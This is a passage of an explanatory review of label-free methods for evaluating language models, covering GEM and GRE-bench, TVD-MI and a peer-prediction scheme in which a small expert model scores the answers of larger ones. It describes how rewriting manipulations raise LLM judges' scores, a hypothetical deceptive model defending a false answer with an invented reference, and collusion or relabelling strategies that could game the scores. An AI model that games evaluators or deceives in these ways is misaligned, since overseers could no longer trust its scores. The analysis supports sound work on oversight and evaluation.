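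GEM did somewhat worse in the 2026 retest. In *Scoring Rules!*, Xu and colleagues ran 30 manipulation tests on seven datasets, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to rewrite the text. GEM scores rose significantly in 7 tests, while four LLM judges each failed between 18 and 26. Five of GEM's seven failures came from ICLR 2026 reviews, where its score rose when the model rephrased a review or made it more positive, more negative, more hedged or more extreme. Padding was the only manipulation that did not significantly raise its score on that dataset, and the only one that did not involve rewriting the whole review, so the increases may come from the way models organise text. Rephrasing had a small effect of 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.17 and 0.25 for the two most robust judges.

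### Ranking twenty models

Xu and colleagues used GEM to build GRE-bench (Generating Review Evaluation Benchmark), which ranks language models by the reviews they write. They gave 20 models the text of the 300 ICLR 2023 papers and asked for a summary, at least four strengths, at least four weaknesses and some questions. Llama 3.1 70B computed the scores. Besides GEM and GEM-S, they used a stricter version that conditions on the abstract and on the strengths and weaknesses that the paper's own authors mention. Half of the models are shown here:

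| Model | GEM | GEM-S (abstract) | GEM-S (abstract and authors' claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 25.8 | 11.5 | 5.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 24.1 | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.8 | 9.6 | 4.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.3 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.7 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3 | 7.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.3 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
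| Gemini Pro | 14.7 | 4.1 | -0.3 |

Within each family, the larger model had the higher GEM score. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the score works. It might also reflect how much each model writes, since a longer list of points has more chances to match one a human made. Across families, the relation between size and score is weaker. For the 11 models with published sizes, the rank correlation is about 0.53, and Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. GRE-bench scores correlated more strongly with HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning (0.74 to 0.84), than with tests of mathematics or coding (0.36 to 0.48 for MATH and HumanEval).

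The ranking changed little when Llama 3.1 8B replaced the 70B model as the scorer. The rank correlations were 0.90 to 0.93, although Claude 2 moved from seventh place to third on GEM. The scores more than doubled, with Claude 3 Opus going from 25.8 to 60.9. The information that two sets of reviews share cannot depend on which model measures it, so at least one of the scorers must be estimating probabilities badly. The smaller model is probably worse at predicting a human review before it is given another review, so any review improves its predictions. Such an error would raise every candidate's score, which may be why the ranking changed little.

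Xu and colleagues also checked whether the scorer's probabilities are consistent. The joint probability of two reviews should be the same whichever one the model reads first. Across 5,328 pairs, the joint probabilities calculated in the two orders had a rank correlation of 0.94. This correlation is only weak evidence that the PMI is reliable, because a joint probability depends heavily on the length of the two reviews, which is the same in either order.

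Changing the rewriting model had a larger effect. With Llama 3.2 90B in place of GPT-4o, the correlations with the original ranking were 0.83 to 0.89. Llama 3 70B rose from 11th to 3rd of 18 models on GEM, but Llama 3.1 70B fell from 6th to 11th, so this doesn't look like a simple bias towards Llama models. Given such shifts, a difference of a few places in the ranking is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

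Nobody seems to have published GRE-bench scores for 2026 models. The newest model in the published results is DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025. Xu and colleagues suggested repeating the benchmark each year on new papers, partly so that models could not have seen the reviews in training. Their run lacks this protection because the ICLR 2023 reviews were public before most of the 20 models came out. *Scoring Rules!* uses ICLR 2026 reviews to test the scores, not to rank models.

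### When human reviewers miss something

Whether human reviewers or models score higher depends on what information the score conditions on. Several of the larger models scored higher than human reviewers on GEM and on GEM-S conditioned on the abstract. When GEM-S also conditioned on the authors' own claims, human reviewers scored higher than every model. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong models list the contributions and limitations that the authors state, while people leave out points they consider obvious.

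A more serious problem is that the credit GEM gives a finding depends on how often human reviewers also make it. Suppose one paper in five has a certain flaw, a candidate model detects it perfectly, and human reviewers never report it by mistake. If humans notice the flaw nine times out of ten, the mutual information between the candidate's reports and theirs is 0.586 bits per paper. If they notice it one time in ten, it falls to 0.048 bits, about a twelfth as much. If they never notice it, the figure is zero. The score can also reward a model for repeating a mistake that human reviewers often make.

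This mattered less for the models of 2024, which mostly had to catch up with human reviewers. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the best models have since done so, and a model could now lose points by replacing common complaints with rarer and better ones. In *Scoring Rules!*, Xu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest, but do not test, richer references such as reviews by expert panels, critiques from debate, or the combined output of several models.

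### Asking whether two texts share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, replaced GEM's token probabilities with a yes-or-no question. A language model acting as a critic reads two responses and judges whether they come from the same source, such as the same news article. Some pairs really do, and others are mismatched. The score is:

TVD-MI score = share of real pairs recognised + share of mismatched pairs recognised - 1

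A critic that guesses gets 0 on average, and a perfect one gets 1. One that recognises 90% of the real pairs and 80% of the mismatched ones gets 0.7. The name stands for total variation distance mutual information. Each possible pair of responses has a gap between how often it occurs and how often it would occur if the responses were unrelated, and this quantity is half the sum of those gaps. The critic's score is a lower bound on it.

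Robertson and Koyejo support this measure with a theorem that limits how much information anyone can reliably certify from a sample without knowing its underlying distribution. For ordinary mutual information, N pairs can support a lower bound of at most log(2kN²), where 1/k is an allowance for error. With 1,000 pairs and k = 10, the limit is about 24 bits, and doubling the sample adds 2 bits. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the corresponding limit hardly restricts it. The theorem does not cover methods like GEM, which uses a language model's prior knowledge of how people write, but GEM depends on that knowledge being right.

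TVD-MI was tested on two translation datasets, seven summarization datasets and ICLR reviews. GPT-4o mini wrote about 30 responses to each item under different instructions, some faithful and others lazy or misleading. Success was measured by AUC, which here is the chance that a pair of faithful responses scores higher than a pair in which one response is lazy or misleading. Random scoring would give 0.5. TVD-MI reached 0.70 to 0.77 on translation and summaries. On nine of the ten datasets, it beat an LLM judge that used the same model and could also see the source. Odd capital letters, tags and padding lowered its AUC on summaries of Reddit posts from 0.77 to between 0.71 and 0.76, while the judge's fell as low as 0.54.

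On ICLR reviews, however, the AUC was only 0.54. Lazy reviews scored 0.89, almost the same as faithful ones (0.90), and human reviews scored 0.82. The human reviews were probably at a disadvantage because GPT-4o mini had written all the others. Robertson and Koyejo say that the score measures information shared with peers, not correctness. They did not test a model that deliberately packs its answer with details from the source. Those details would make the critic's task easier without making the answer better.

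Comparing every pair of candidates requires 870 comparisons per item for 30 candidates. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (Robertson, 2025) reduces this number by assuming that a candidate's score on an item is roughly the candidate's ability minus the item's difficulty. On medical summaries, a third of the scores were enough to reproduce the full ranking almost exactly (rank correlation 0.97). On ICLR reviews, the resulting ranking separated good candidates from bad ones only weakly (AUC 0.65).

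TVD-MI also misses a lot of damage, probably because half a review is often enough to show which paper it is about. In *Scoring Rules!*, Xu and colleagues modified it by splitting each reference into statements and asking the critic whether the candidate supports each one. The score is the share of statements supported in the matching reference minus the share supported in references for other items. A review that supports 6 of 10 points in a human review of the same paper and 2 of 10 in a review of another paper scores 0.4. Generic praise adds little to the score because it fits both human reviews.

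| Score | Manipulations that raised it (of 30) | Damage it missed (of 37) | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 7 | 5 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| TVD-MI | 0 | 15 | 0.04 to 0.29 |
| TVD-MI by statement | 0 | 3 | 0.20 to 0.47 |
| Four LLM judges | 18 to 26 | 4 to 10 | 0.21 to 0.63 |

The statement version looks like the best of these scores where manipulation is a concern. Its critic was Claude Haiku 4.5, which failed 20 of the 30 manipulation tests when it graded texts directly, so the gain comes from the question the critic is asked rather than from a better model. But Xu and colleagues chose the manipulations in advance, and a model trained to maximise the score might find others, so they recommend tests in which an adversary searches for new ones.

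### When the references are machine-written

Xu and colleagues warn that GEM might rank GPT-4o first if every reviewer submitted a GPT-4o review. This is already a practical concern for a new run of GRE-bench. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by the AI-text detection company Pangram Labs that about 21% of the official ICLR 2026 reviews were fully AI-generated.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem for simpler data in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. In their setting, workers are paid to label comments as toxic or to choose the better of two answers, and some copy a language model's labels. Their method builds on Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which subtracts agreement across different tasks from agreement on the same task. The requester also labels the tasks with a language model, and compares tasks only when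 they have the same machine label.

Suppose that, among the comments the model labels toxic, two careful workers each call 70% toxic and agree with each other on 80%. They would agree 58% of the time when labeling two different comments from this group, so they score 0.80 - 0.58 = 0.22. Two workers who copy the model's labels call every comment in the group toxic, so they always agree, whether they label the same comment or different ones, and they score zero.

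To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the workers in real datasets with simulated cheaters. Some copied GPT-4, while others answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. On a dataset of preferences between answers, the AUC for telling workers from cheaters was 0.85, versus 0.70 for the same method without the machine labels. Before conditioning, GPT-4's labels on this dataset shared more information with human labels than two experts' labels shared with each other, so copying GPT-4 could have earned a higher score than expert work. On three datasets about hateful, offensive and toxic comments, the AUC improved by only 0.01 to 0.02.

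The method works best when the requester uses the same model as the cheats, because labels from different models can stay correlated with human labels after conditioning. It is designed to catch people who copy or guess on some of their tasks. It may miss a worker who does the task and then blends her answer with the model's. Protection against such blending requires the requester's labels to explain nearly all of the correlation between the cheats' labels, and in the data they did not.

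In GRE-bench, using one model's review as the synopsis would have a similar effect, but it would also remove credit for correct points that other models' reviews share with it. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by studying tasks where human judgment is the standard. That is harder to assume for technical reviews.

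## How does a small model score the answers of larger ones?

GRE-bench scores language models against human reviewers, so a model gets no credit for points the reviewers missed. Qiu and colleagues use other models' answers instead of human references. Several models, the participants, answer the same question, and another model, the expert, scores each answer by how much it helps predict the other participants' answers. The expert can be far smaller than the participants.

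### Three friends and a debate

Schoenebeck and Yu, in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, designed the original version for people. In their example, three friends have watched a political debate, and an organiser wants to know who each thinks won. Two of the friends write down a verdict. The third, the expert, forecasts what one of them (the target) wrote, then reads what the other (the source) wrote and forecasts again. The organiser pays the expert for the accuracy of both forecasts, and pays the source for making the second forecast more accurate. The target earns nothing, but neither writer knows while writing who will be the source, so both have a reason to be honest. Unlike the organiser in Miller and colleagues' mechanism, this one doesn't need to know how often each pair of reports occurs, because the expert supplies the probabilities.

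Qiu and colleagues extend this to any number of participants and experts. The experts only forecast. Every participant takes a turn as source and as target with each of the others, using the same answer in both roles. In each round the source gains:

log P(target's answer given source's answer) - log P(target's answer)

A participant's score on a question is its average gain over all targets and experts.

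A separate expert makes the forecasts because the method fails if participants forecast each other's answers, as the people in the circle puzzle do. Qiu and colleagues explain why in their talk. If a participant earns points for predicting the others and for being hard to predict, it can forecast honestly and answer the question at random. When the expert makes the forecasts, a participant contributes only its answer, so it can earn points only by giving an answer that helps the expert.

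Each expert also gets its own score, which is the sum of the two log-probabilities rather than their difference. Without the second term, an expert could understate the probability of the target's answer and make every source look helpful. Qiu and colleagues did not use this score in their experiments. They argue that small models work well as experts and tend not to be deceptive, and they keep the score as an option in case even small models become untrustworthy.

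### The two prompts

The scoring works as follows.

1. Each participant answers every question. Qiu and colleagues sampled the answers at temperature 1.0, which means that the model draws each token according to its own probabilities instead of always taking the likeliest one. They capped answers at 512 tokens.
2. For the question being scored, a program picks three earlier questions at random and looks up what the source and the target answered.
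3. The program puts these into a prompt in which the source is a student called Alice and the target a student called Bob. The prompt ends at the point where Bob's new answer should begin.
4. The program appends the answer that Bob actually gave and adds up the log-probabilities the expert assigns to its tokens. The expert doesn't write anything itself.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 with a prompt that leaves Alice out, and subtracts the second result from the first.

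| Part of the prompt | With the source | Without the source |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Alice and Bob are students who answer independently | Bob is a student who answers questions |
| Three earlier questions | Alice's and Bob's answers | Bob's answers |
| New question | Alice's answer | Nothing |
| Appended text | Bob's actual answer | Bob's actual answer |

The three examples show the expert how long Bob's answers are, how he lays out a calculation and how reliable he seems to be. Both prompts contain this information, so most of its effect cancels out when the program subtracts. Both also contain the new question, which works like the synopsis in GSPPM, so Alice gains little by repeating the question.

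The examples also show how Alice's answers relate to Bob's. If the two disagreed on all three earlier questions, the expert can expect them to disagree again. But the prompt doesn't mark any answer as right or wrong, so an expert too weak to solve the questions may notice that the students disagree but not be able to tell which one is lying.

This affects how much Alice loses by lying. Miller and colleagues' organiser takes every report at face value, which heavily penalises reversing a verdict. An expert that had learned from the examples that Alice always lies could reverse her answers, so she would lose nothing by lying on a yes-or-no question. If there are four equally likely options and she picks a wrong one at random, her answer rules out only one option, which gives 0.415 bits of information about the correct answer, compared with 2 bits for naming it. Free-form questions have many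 more wrong answers, so a lie reveals even less. In any case, three examples are probably too few for a model with 135 million parameters to learn to reverse a liar's answers.

The second prompt omits Alice's three earlier answers as well as her new one, so the difference between the two prompts is not exactly the PMI of the two new answers. Part of her score may come from information about Bob in her earlier answers, or from the effect of a longer prompt on a small model. A cleaner comparison would keep her earlier answers in both prompts and remove only the new one from the second.

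### One question, three participants

Suppose the question is how fast a train travels on average if it covers 120 km in an hour and a half. Participant X divides correctly, gets 80 km/h and explains each step. Participant Y also answers 80 km/h, but more briefly. Participant Z, a deceptive model, multiplies instead of dividing and defends 180 km/h at length with an invented textbook reference. The table gives made-up log-probabilities in bits for one expert, with the source's gain in brackets.

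| Target | No source | Source X | Source Y | Source Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | -120 | | -102 (+18) | -116 (+4) |
| Y | -90 | -70 (+20) | | -93 (-3) |
| Z | -160 | -153 (+7) | -155 (+5) | |
| Total gain | | 27 | 23 | 1 |
| Average gain | | 13.5 | 11.5 | 0.5 |

The ranking is X, Y, Z. X and Y score well mainly because each helps predict the other. Z's answer makes Y's less likely because it leads the expert to predict 180. X's answer still helps a little to predict Z's, since both use the same two numbers and Z's false calculation shares some of X's wording.

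Very little of X's 20-bit gain comes from the final answer. Suppose the expert gives the "80" in Y's answer a probability of 0.25 before reading X's answer and 0.8 after. That accounts for 1.68 bits. The other 18.32 come from the rest of Y's text, such as the formula, the units and the order of the steps.

### Which terms belong in the score

Qiu and colleagues give the procedure as Algorithm 1, which loops over all participants as targets, including the source. Their count of n²m rounds, for n participants and m experts, also includes these pairings of a participant with itself. Their proof and Algorithm 2, a variant in the appendix, leave them out.

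The difference matters because an expert that has just read an answer can predict the same answer almost perfectly. If the expert needs 5 bits to encode the repeated answer, being paired with itself gains X 115 bits, Y 85 and Z 155. Z would then come first, because its long and unusual answer was the hardest to predict beforehand. Self-pairs would also break the guarantee of honesty, since a participant could raise its score by writing something improbable.

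| Scoring rule (totals in bits) | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other participants only | 27 | 23 | 1 |
| With self-pairs | 142 | 108 | 156 |
| Other participants only, first forecast subtracted three times | 527 | 583 | 421 |

Anyone rebuilding the method should therefore leave out self-pairs, and anyone reusing the paper's released code should check which version of the loop it contains.

The last row of the table follows the original payment rule, in which Schoenebeck and Yu subtract the log score of the first forecast from the source's payment three times. The payments to the expert and the source then add up to twice the improvement in the forecast, so the group earns the most in total when everyone is honest. The extra subtractions don't change the source's incentives, but they would distort a ranking. In the example, Y comes first because it faces the two targets with the longest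 answers. Qiu and colleagues subtract the term only once, which makes the score more stable but loses the guarantee about the group's total.

### How many participants and experts

Two participants alone would tie, like the two reviewers, if the expert's probabilities were correct. Any ranking of them must therefore come from inconsistencies in the expert's probabilities or from the earlier answers in the prompts. Qiu and colleagues report that the method still often works with two participants.

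A larger group also gives a participant more reason to share what it knows. In their talk, Qiu and colleagues point out that a participant gains nothing by reporting a fact if it is sure no other participant's answer depends on that fact. It can rarely be sure of this in a large and varied group. They describe this as a heuristic, not a robust solution, and suggest adding human participants to make the group more varied.

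Most of the experiments used one expert. Qiu and colleagues chose it by testing several models on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the one that worked best, and they recommend that others do the same. Choosing the expert this way requires an answer key, even though scoring does not.

The two algorithms combine several experts differently. Algorithm 1 computes each expert's gain and adds the gains up. Algorithm 2 averages the experts' probabilities and then takes the logarithm, as the theorem about experts with different beliefs requires. The difference can be large for long texts, although Qiu and colleagues call it minor. Suppose reading the source's answer raises a small expert's log-probability for the target's answer from -100 to -90 bits and lowers a large expert's from -80 to -85. The average gain is +2.5 bits. If the program averages the probabilities first,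 the gain is about -5 bits, almost exactly the large expert's gain. A probability of 2 to the power of -85 is 32 times one of 2 to the power of -90, so the average depends mostly on the expert that gives the text the higher probability.

Qiu and colleagues also tried giving small experts more weight, because small experts did better in their tests. Each expert's weight is proportional to its size raised to a power α, which is usually negative. With α = -1, which worked best, experts of 135 million, 500 million and 7 billion parameters get weights of 78%, 21% and 1.5%.

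The effect of these weights depends on what they multiply. The main text refers to Algorithm 2, where they multiply probabilities, but a figure caption describes a weighted sum of log-probabilities. If the two experts in the example have 135 million and 7 billion parameters, the small one gets 98% of the weight:

| How to combine the two experts | Equal weights | Weights with α = -1 |
|---|---|---|
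| Average the log-probabilities | +2.5 | +9.7 |
| Average the probabilities, then take the log | -5.0 | -3.6 |

With weighted probabilities, the large expert still determines the sign of the result, even though it has only 2% of the weight. Weighting the log-probabilities seems closer to the intended method, because the small expert then dominates the result.

### Full reasoning or final answer

The expert scores the participants' reasoning as well as their conclusions. Qiu and colleagues say typical responses are 300 to 1,000 words long, although their cap of 512 tokens allows only about 400 words of ordinary English. Reasoning makes up most of the text, so it largely determines the score.

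An organiser could also score only the final answers. The expert would then compare short texts such as "80 km/h", so wording would hardly matter. But a participant that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning would score as well as one that reasoned correctly. The method also wouldn't work for essays or open-ended arguments, which have no short final answer.

Scoring the full text brings back some of the shortcuts that Lu and colleagues removed by having another model rewrite the reviews. The three examples reduce the shortcuts that come from general habits of style, because they show the expert how Bob writes before it gets Alice's new answer, but they help less with choices specific to the question. If two participants are copies of the same model, they may solve an equation in the same order with the same symbols, and each will earn points because its notation helps the expert predict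 the other's.

The full text also makes the prompts long. The prompt with the source contains seven answers, and the program appends an eighth, so the answers alone can reach 4,096 tokens. Anyone using a very small expert has to check that the prompt fits in its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once.

### What it costs

Qiu and colleagues report that scoring two 8-billion-parameter participants on about 37,000 questions with a 7-billion-parameter expert takes 20 to 80 GPU hours on Nvidia A100 chips, or about 2 to 8 seconds of one chip's time per question. An LLM judge of the same size takes 10 to 30 GPU hours, but that is for one participant. If judging two takes twice as long, the judge needs 20 to 60 hours, compared with 20 to 80 for peer prediction.

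The gap in computation between peer prediction and a judge widens as the group grows. A judge reads each answer once, so its work grows in proportion to the number of participants. Peer prediction needs a separate calculation for every ordered pair of participants, plus one for each target without a source. The program can reuse a target's no-source calculation for all sources if it keeps the same three examples. With one expert, that makes 4 calculations per question for two participants, 16 for four and 100 for ten. A smaller expert offsets some of the added computation, since a model with 135 million parameters needs roughly a fiftieth of the computation per token of one with 7 billion.

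### Why the scores are relative

X's average of 13.5 bits depends on the other participants as well as on X's answer, so it does not measure how truthful X is. If a second deceptive model replaced Y, X might average 7 bits with the same answer, because neither remaining target would be easy to predict from that answer. The average also depends on the length of the other participants' answers and, as with GEM, on the model that computes it. Scores are therefore comparable only within one group of participants that answered the same questions and had the same experts.

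Qiu and colleagues consider this sufficient for many purposes. A developer may only need to know whether a new version of a model is better than the last one or just more convincing. They also suggest combining many comparisons into Elo ratings, which chess players use and which the website Chatbot Arena has applied to language models. Elo ratings put all the models on one scale, but they still show only how the models compare with each other.

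Another proposed use of the scores is deciding whether a model meets the standard for release. Because the scores are relative, the developer needs a reference point, such as a model in the group whose accuracy is already known. Without one, the highest-ranked model could be only the least deceptive in a bad group.

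## What do the theorems guarantee, and under what assumptions?

Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems about whether a participant can expect a higher score under their method by reporting something other than its honest answer. Theorem 1 assumes that all participants and experts share one prior. Theorem 2 lets their priors differ by a limited amount, but it requires many participants and experts. Neither theorem guarantees that a high-scoring answer is correct.

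### Theorem 1: a shared prior

The theorem starts from a joint probability distribution over the honest answers of all the participants, which every participant and expert knows. A strategy is a rule that turns a participant's honest answer into the answer it reports. The theorem then makes two claims:

- Honesty by everyone is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, so nobody can expect to gain by lying alone.
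- No other equilibrium gives an agent a higher expected score.

Suppose a question has four options, equally likely to be correct, and each participant independently picks the right one 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. Two honest participants then agree with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.52. Given the source's honest answer, an honest target picks each of the other three options with probability 0.16.

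The proof has three steps.

1. **The expert.** Its score is the sum of the two log-probabilities it gives to the target's answer, and the log scoring rule pays best for true beliefs. It therefore forecasts 0.25 for each option at first, and 0.52 or 0.16 after reading the source.
2. **The source.** An honest answer gains 0.240 bits on average. If the source names an option it does not believe in, the expert forecasts from the wrong answer and the average falls to -0.372. The loss of 0.612 bits is the KL divergence between the forecast that the honest answer would have produced and the forecast that the false one did produce. A KL divergence is never negative, so no false answer can beat the honest one.
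3. **Other equilibria.** In any other equilibrium, the experts know the participants' strategies and forecast the answers they will actually report. The source's average gain is then the mutual information between the two reports. By the data processing inequality, changing the source's answers cannot raise it, and neither can changing the target's.

The third step improves on Miller and colleagues' method, under which two reviewers could gain by always writing "sound". Here the expert already expects both to write "sound", so the expert learns nothing about one reviewer's answer from reading the other's. The table gives the average gain in the four-option example when the expert knows everyone's strategy.

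| Source | Target | Average gain, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.240 |
| Names the next letter (A becomes B, D becomes A) | Does the same | 0.240 |
| Names a random option it thinks is wrong | Honest | 0.034 |
| Names a random option it thinks is wrong | Does the same | 0.003 |
| Always "A" | Always "A" | 0 |

Schoenebeck and Yu, whose three-person mechanism is the model for Theorem 1, prove that a participant who lies alone scores strictly lower than an honest one. They assume that any two different answers from the source lead to different forecasts, at least for some of the things the expert might already know. Qiu and colleagues don't make this assumption, so they prove only that a lone liar scores no higher. The difference matters for long answers, where a participant can give a false date without lowering its score if nobody else's answer depends on the date.

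### Lies that a reader could undo

The second row of the table is a tie because moving every answer to the next letter loses no information. Anyone who knows the rule can reverse it. Schoenebeck and Yu prove that, under a similar assumption, only reversible rules of this kind keep all the information, so any other way of altering the answers lowers the score. They consider the equilibria that use these rules unnatural, and point out that reaching them takes participants as much work as answering honestly. Kong and Schoenebeck's result implies that no scheme that works without the prior can avoid the tie.

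A question with four options allows 23 relabellings besides the honest one. Free text allows far more, since participants could negate each conclusion or add 10 to every number. A participant that relabels its answers alone can't profit unless the expert has learned to decode them. If all participants use the same rule, the expert doesn't need to decode anything, because their answers agree just as often as honest ones would.

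With a real language model as the expert, the two strategies may score differently, and the lie may even score higher. In the train example, the "80" in the target's answer added 1.68 bits to the source's score. If both participants add 10 and write "90", the expert might give this unexpected number a probability of 0.01 before seeing the source's answer and 0.5 after, which would add 5.64 bits. Theorem 1 excludes this case because it assumes an expert whose initial probabilities already account for the added 10.

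### An expert that doesn't know the true probabilities

Qiu and colleagues use a language model as the expert and don't train it during the experiment. The model isn't given the participants' strategies, and its probabilities are only estimates. In this case, by Lu and colleagues' theorem, a participant can gain at most ε by misreporting, where ε is the expert's average loss from its errors.

That limit can exceed the whole reward for honesty. The two reviewers in the first example agree on 68% of papers, but suppose the expert believes they agree on 95%. An honest reviewer then averages -0.433 bits, because the expert's forecast is badly wrong whenever the two disagree. A reviewer who writes something empty leaves the forecast at 50% and scores zero, so an overconfident expert can make an empty review score higher than an honest one.

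The reply that Qiu and colleagues gave in their talk is to reward the expert for accurate forecasts. Under Theorem 1 this works, as the first step of the proof shows. But it also gives the expert a stake in how predictable the participants are. The expected payments for one source, one target and one expert in the four-option example are:

| Payment, bits | Everyone honest | Everyone always answers "A" |
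|---|---|---|
| Expert | -3.76 | 0 |
| Source, as Qiu and colleagues pay it | 0.24 | 0 |
| Total | -3.52 | 0 |
| Source, as Schoenebeck and Yu pay it | 4.24 | 0 |
| Total | 0.48 | 0 |

The expert earns most when every answer is the same. The second claim of Theorem 1 is therefore true of participants but not of experts, and the published proof covers only participants. Under Qiu and colleagues' payments, the group's total payment is also higher when nobody says anything informative. Schoenebeck and Yu prevent this by subtracting the first forecast's score three times. Leaving out this subtraction does no harm while the expert is frozen, but it could matter if a developer trained experts and participants together and they learned to cooperate. Qiu and colleagues list training all the roles together as future work.

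Schoenebeck and Yu also considered using a learning algorithm as the expert. They worried that it might not forecast noticeably better after reading just one more answer, which would make the source's payment mostly noise. They think a second mechanism may be more robust. It pays the target, instead of the source, for the improvement in the forecast of the target's answer, and it lets the expert read everyone else's answers before its second forecast. Because PMI is symmetric, the target has the same reason to be honest under the log scoring rule. That incentive can fail under other rules. They give an example with a quadratic rule in which an honest target earns 0.0878 and one that misreports earns 0.0990. Qiu and colleagues built on the first mechanism, so their expert reads one source at a time.

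### Theorem 2: priors that differ

Language models trained on different data won't share a prior. Theorem 2 assumes instead that each participant and expert draws its prior from one population of priors, and it limits how much those priors can vary:

- I0 limits the PMI between two participants' answers within any one prior. It would be large if one answer could make another, otherwise very unlikely, answer almost certain.
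- L0 limits the disagreement between priors. If one prior gives an answer the probability p, another must give it at least p divided by e^L0 and at most p times e^L0.

With enough participants and experts, honesty is then an ε-equilibrium, which means that nobody can expect to gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. The guarantee may fail with a small probability δ, in case the draw of priors is unlucky. The number of experts has to be at least about

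(16 × L0 / ε²) × log(L0 / ε² + 1/δ)

The next table works this out with δ = 0.05 and natural logarithms, so that ε is in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

| Largest disagreement about an answer | L0 | Experts for ε = 1 | Experts for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.69 | 34 | 5,000 |
| Factor of 10 | 2.30 | 114 | 20,300 |
| Factor of 97 (four options, none ever below 1%) | 4.57 | 234 | 45,200 |
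| Half a nat per token over 400 tokens | 200 | 17,300 | 3.2 million |

For the four-option question, a guarantee with ε = 1 isn't useful, since lying lowers the score by only 0.42 nats. The third row shows that even a question with four options could need 45,000 experts for a meaningful guarantee, and most of the experiments used one. The gains are larger for written answers, so ε = 1 might be good enough for them, but they also allow far more disagreement.

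The real requirement is probably higher still. The bound relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to fall from the true average. Under that inequality, the required sample size normally grows with the square of the range of the values, but L0 appears in this bound only to the first power.

Another problem with the proof is that it compares the result of Algorithm 2, which Theorem 2 covers, with a geometric mean. A geometric mean comes from averaging the logarithms of the experts' probabilities, but Algorithm 2 averages the probabilities themselves. If half the experts give an answer a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.3. Adding experts brings the score closer to 0.5 rather than 0.3.

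Adding participants and experts also can't change what a single participant believes. The proof first gives every participant the average prior, then relaxes this by averaging over a large group. Suppose that all the experts think half of papers are sound, and one reviewer is convinced that 95% are. She and the experts all believe that reviewers are right 80% of the time. If she judges a paper unsound, she still thinks there is a 0.70 probability that her peer will call it sound, because of her prior. Under her beliefs, the expected score is -0.31 bits for an honest "unsound" and +0.11 for a false "sound", so she expects to do better by lying, however many experts agree with each other. This is the old problem of a rater who trusts her own prior over the organiser's. At best, Theorem 2 makes honesty a good policy for a participant that doesn't know how its prior differs from the average.

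Theorem 2 shows that small disagreements, many participants and many experts help. Given the size of the bound and the gaps in the proof, a developer can't use the theorem to conclude that a particular group of models is large enough.

### What counts as an honest answer

In both theorems, a participant is honest if it reports its own signal, whatever that signal is. The people who set the circle question in 1982 were honest in this sense, because they wrongly believed that the answer was 3. The theorems give a model an incentive to report its beliefs but not to make them accurate. If most participants share a mistake, reporting it can earn a high score, as a later section discusses.

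The theorems also assume that a participant's report depends only on its honest answer, but a real participant sees the whole question and can use any part of it. Suppose two models open every answer with a phrase derived from the first word of the question. Each opening helps predict the other, though neither contains any information about the correct answer. An ideal expert would work out the phrase from the question and give the source no credit for it, but a small model in that role may not be able to.

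A participant may also know more than its report can express. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies graders who form a fine-grained impression of an essay but can only report "high" or "low". In the paper's main example, the impression is the essay's quality plus the grader's error, both drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The organiser pays for agreement and asks graders to report "high" whenever their impression is above 0.1. A grader whose impression is 0.11 thinks there is only a 48% chance that her peer will report "high", so she reports "low". Other graders just above the threshold do the same. This raises the effective threshold, which leads more graders to switch, until everyone reports "low" for every essay.

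Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which subtracts agreement across different tasks, prevents this collapse. But Frongillo and colleagues find that the rule often has only one informative threshold at which graders will stay, and the organiser can't choose it. They did not study the log-based score that Qiu and colleagues use, but a calculation with the same normal distributions suggests that it has the same limitation. If the threshold is 1 and the expert knows this, a grader exactly at the threshold expects 0.08 bits more for "high" than for "low". Graders just below the threshold will start to say "high", so the threshold will drift down towards 0, the middle of the distribution.

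A developer who scored only one-word verdicts such as "safe" and "unsafe" might want "unsafe" to cover even a small risk, but the score could push the models towards using the word for the riskier half of cases. Scoring full answers should help, because they can include the model's estimate of the risk.

### An equilibrium is not a training result

Both theorems consider one participant that changes its strategy while the others stay honest. Training may not work like this. If all the participants are copies of one model, each update changes all of them at once, and the theorems don't determine which way the score will move them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion. In their talk, they again suggested, only as a heuristic, using a large and diverse group, much as blockchains rely on many independent members.

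An equilibrium is a point where learning could stop, but even without collusion, whether agents reach it depends on where they start and how they learn. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes simulated populations whose members gradually switch to whichever strategy is earning more, in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*. In one test case, half of the items are good, and honest raters give a positive report on 90% of good items and 60% of bad ones. Under Miller and colleagues' method with the log rule, the simulated population was much more likely to end up giving the same report on everything than to end up honest.

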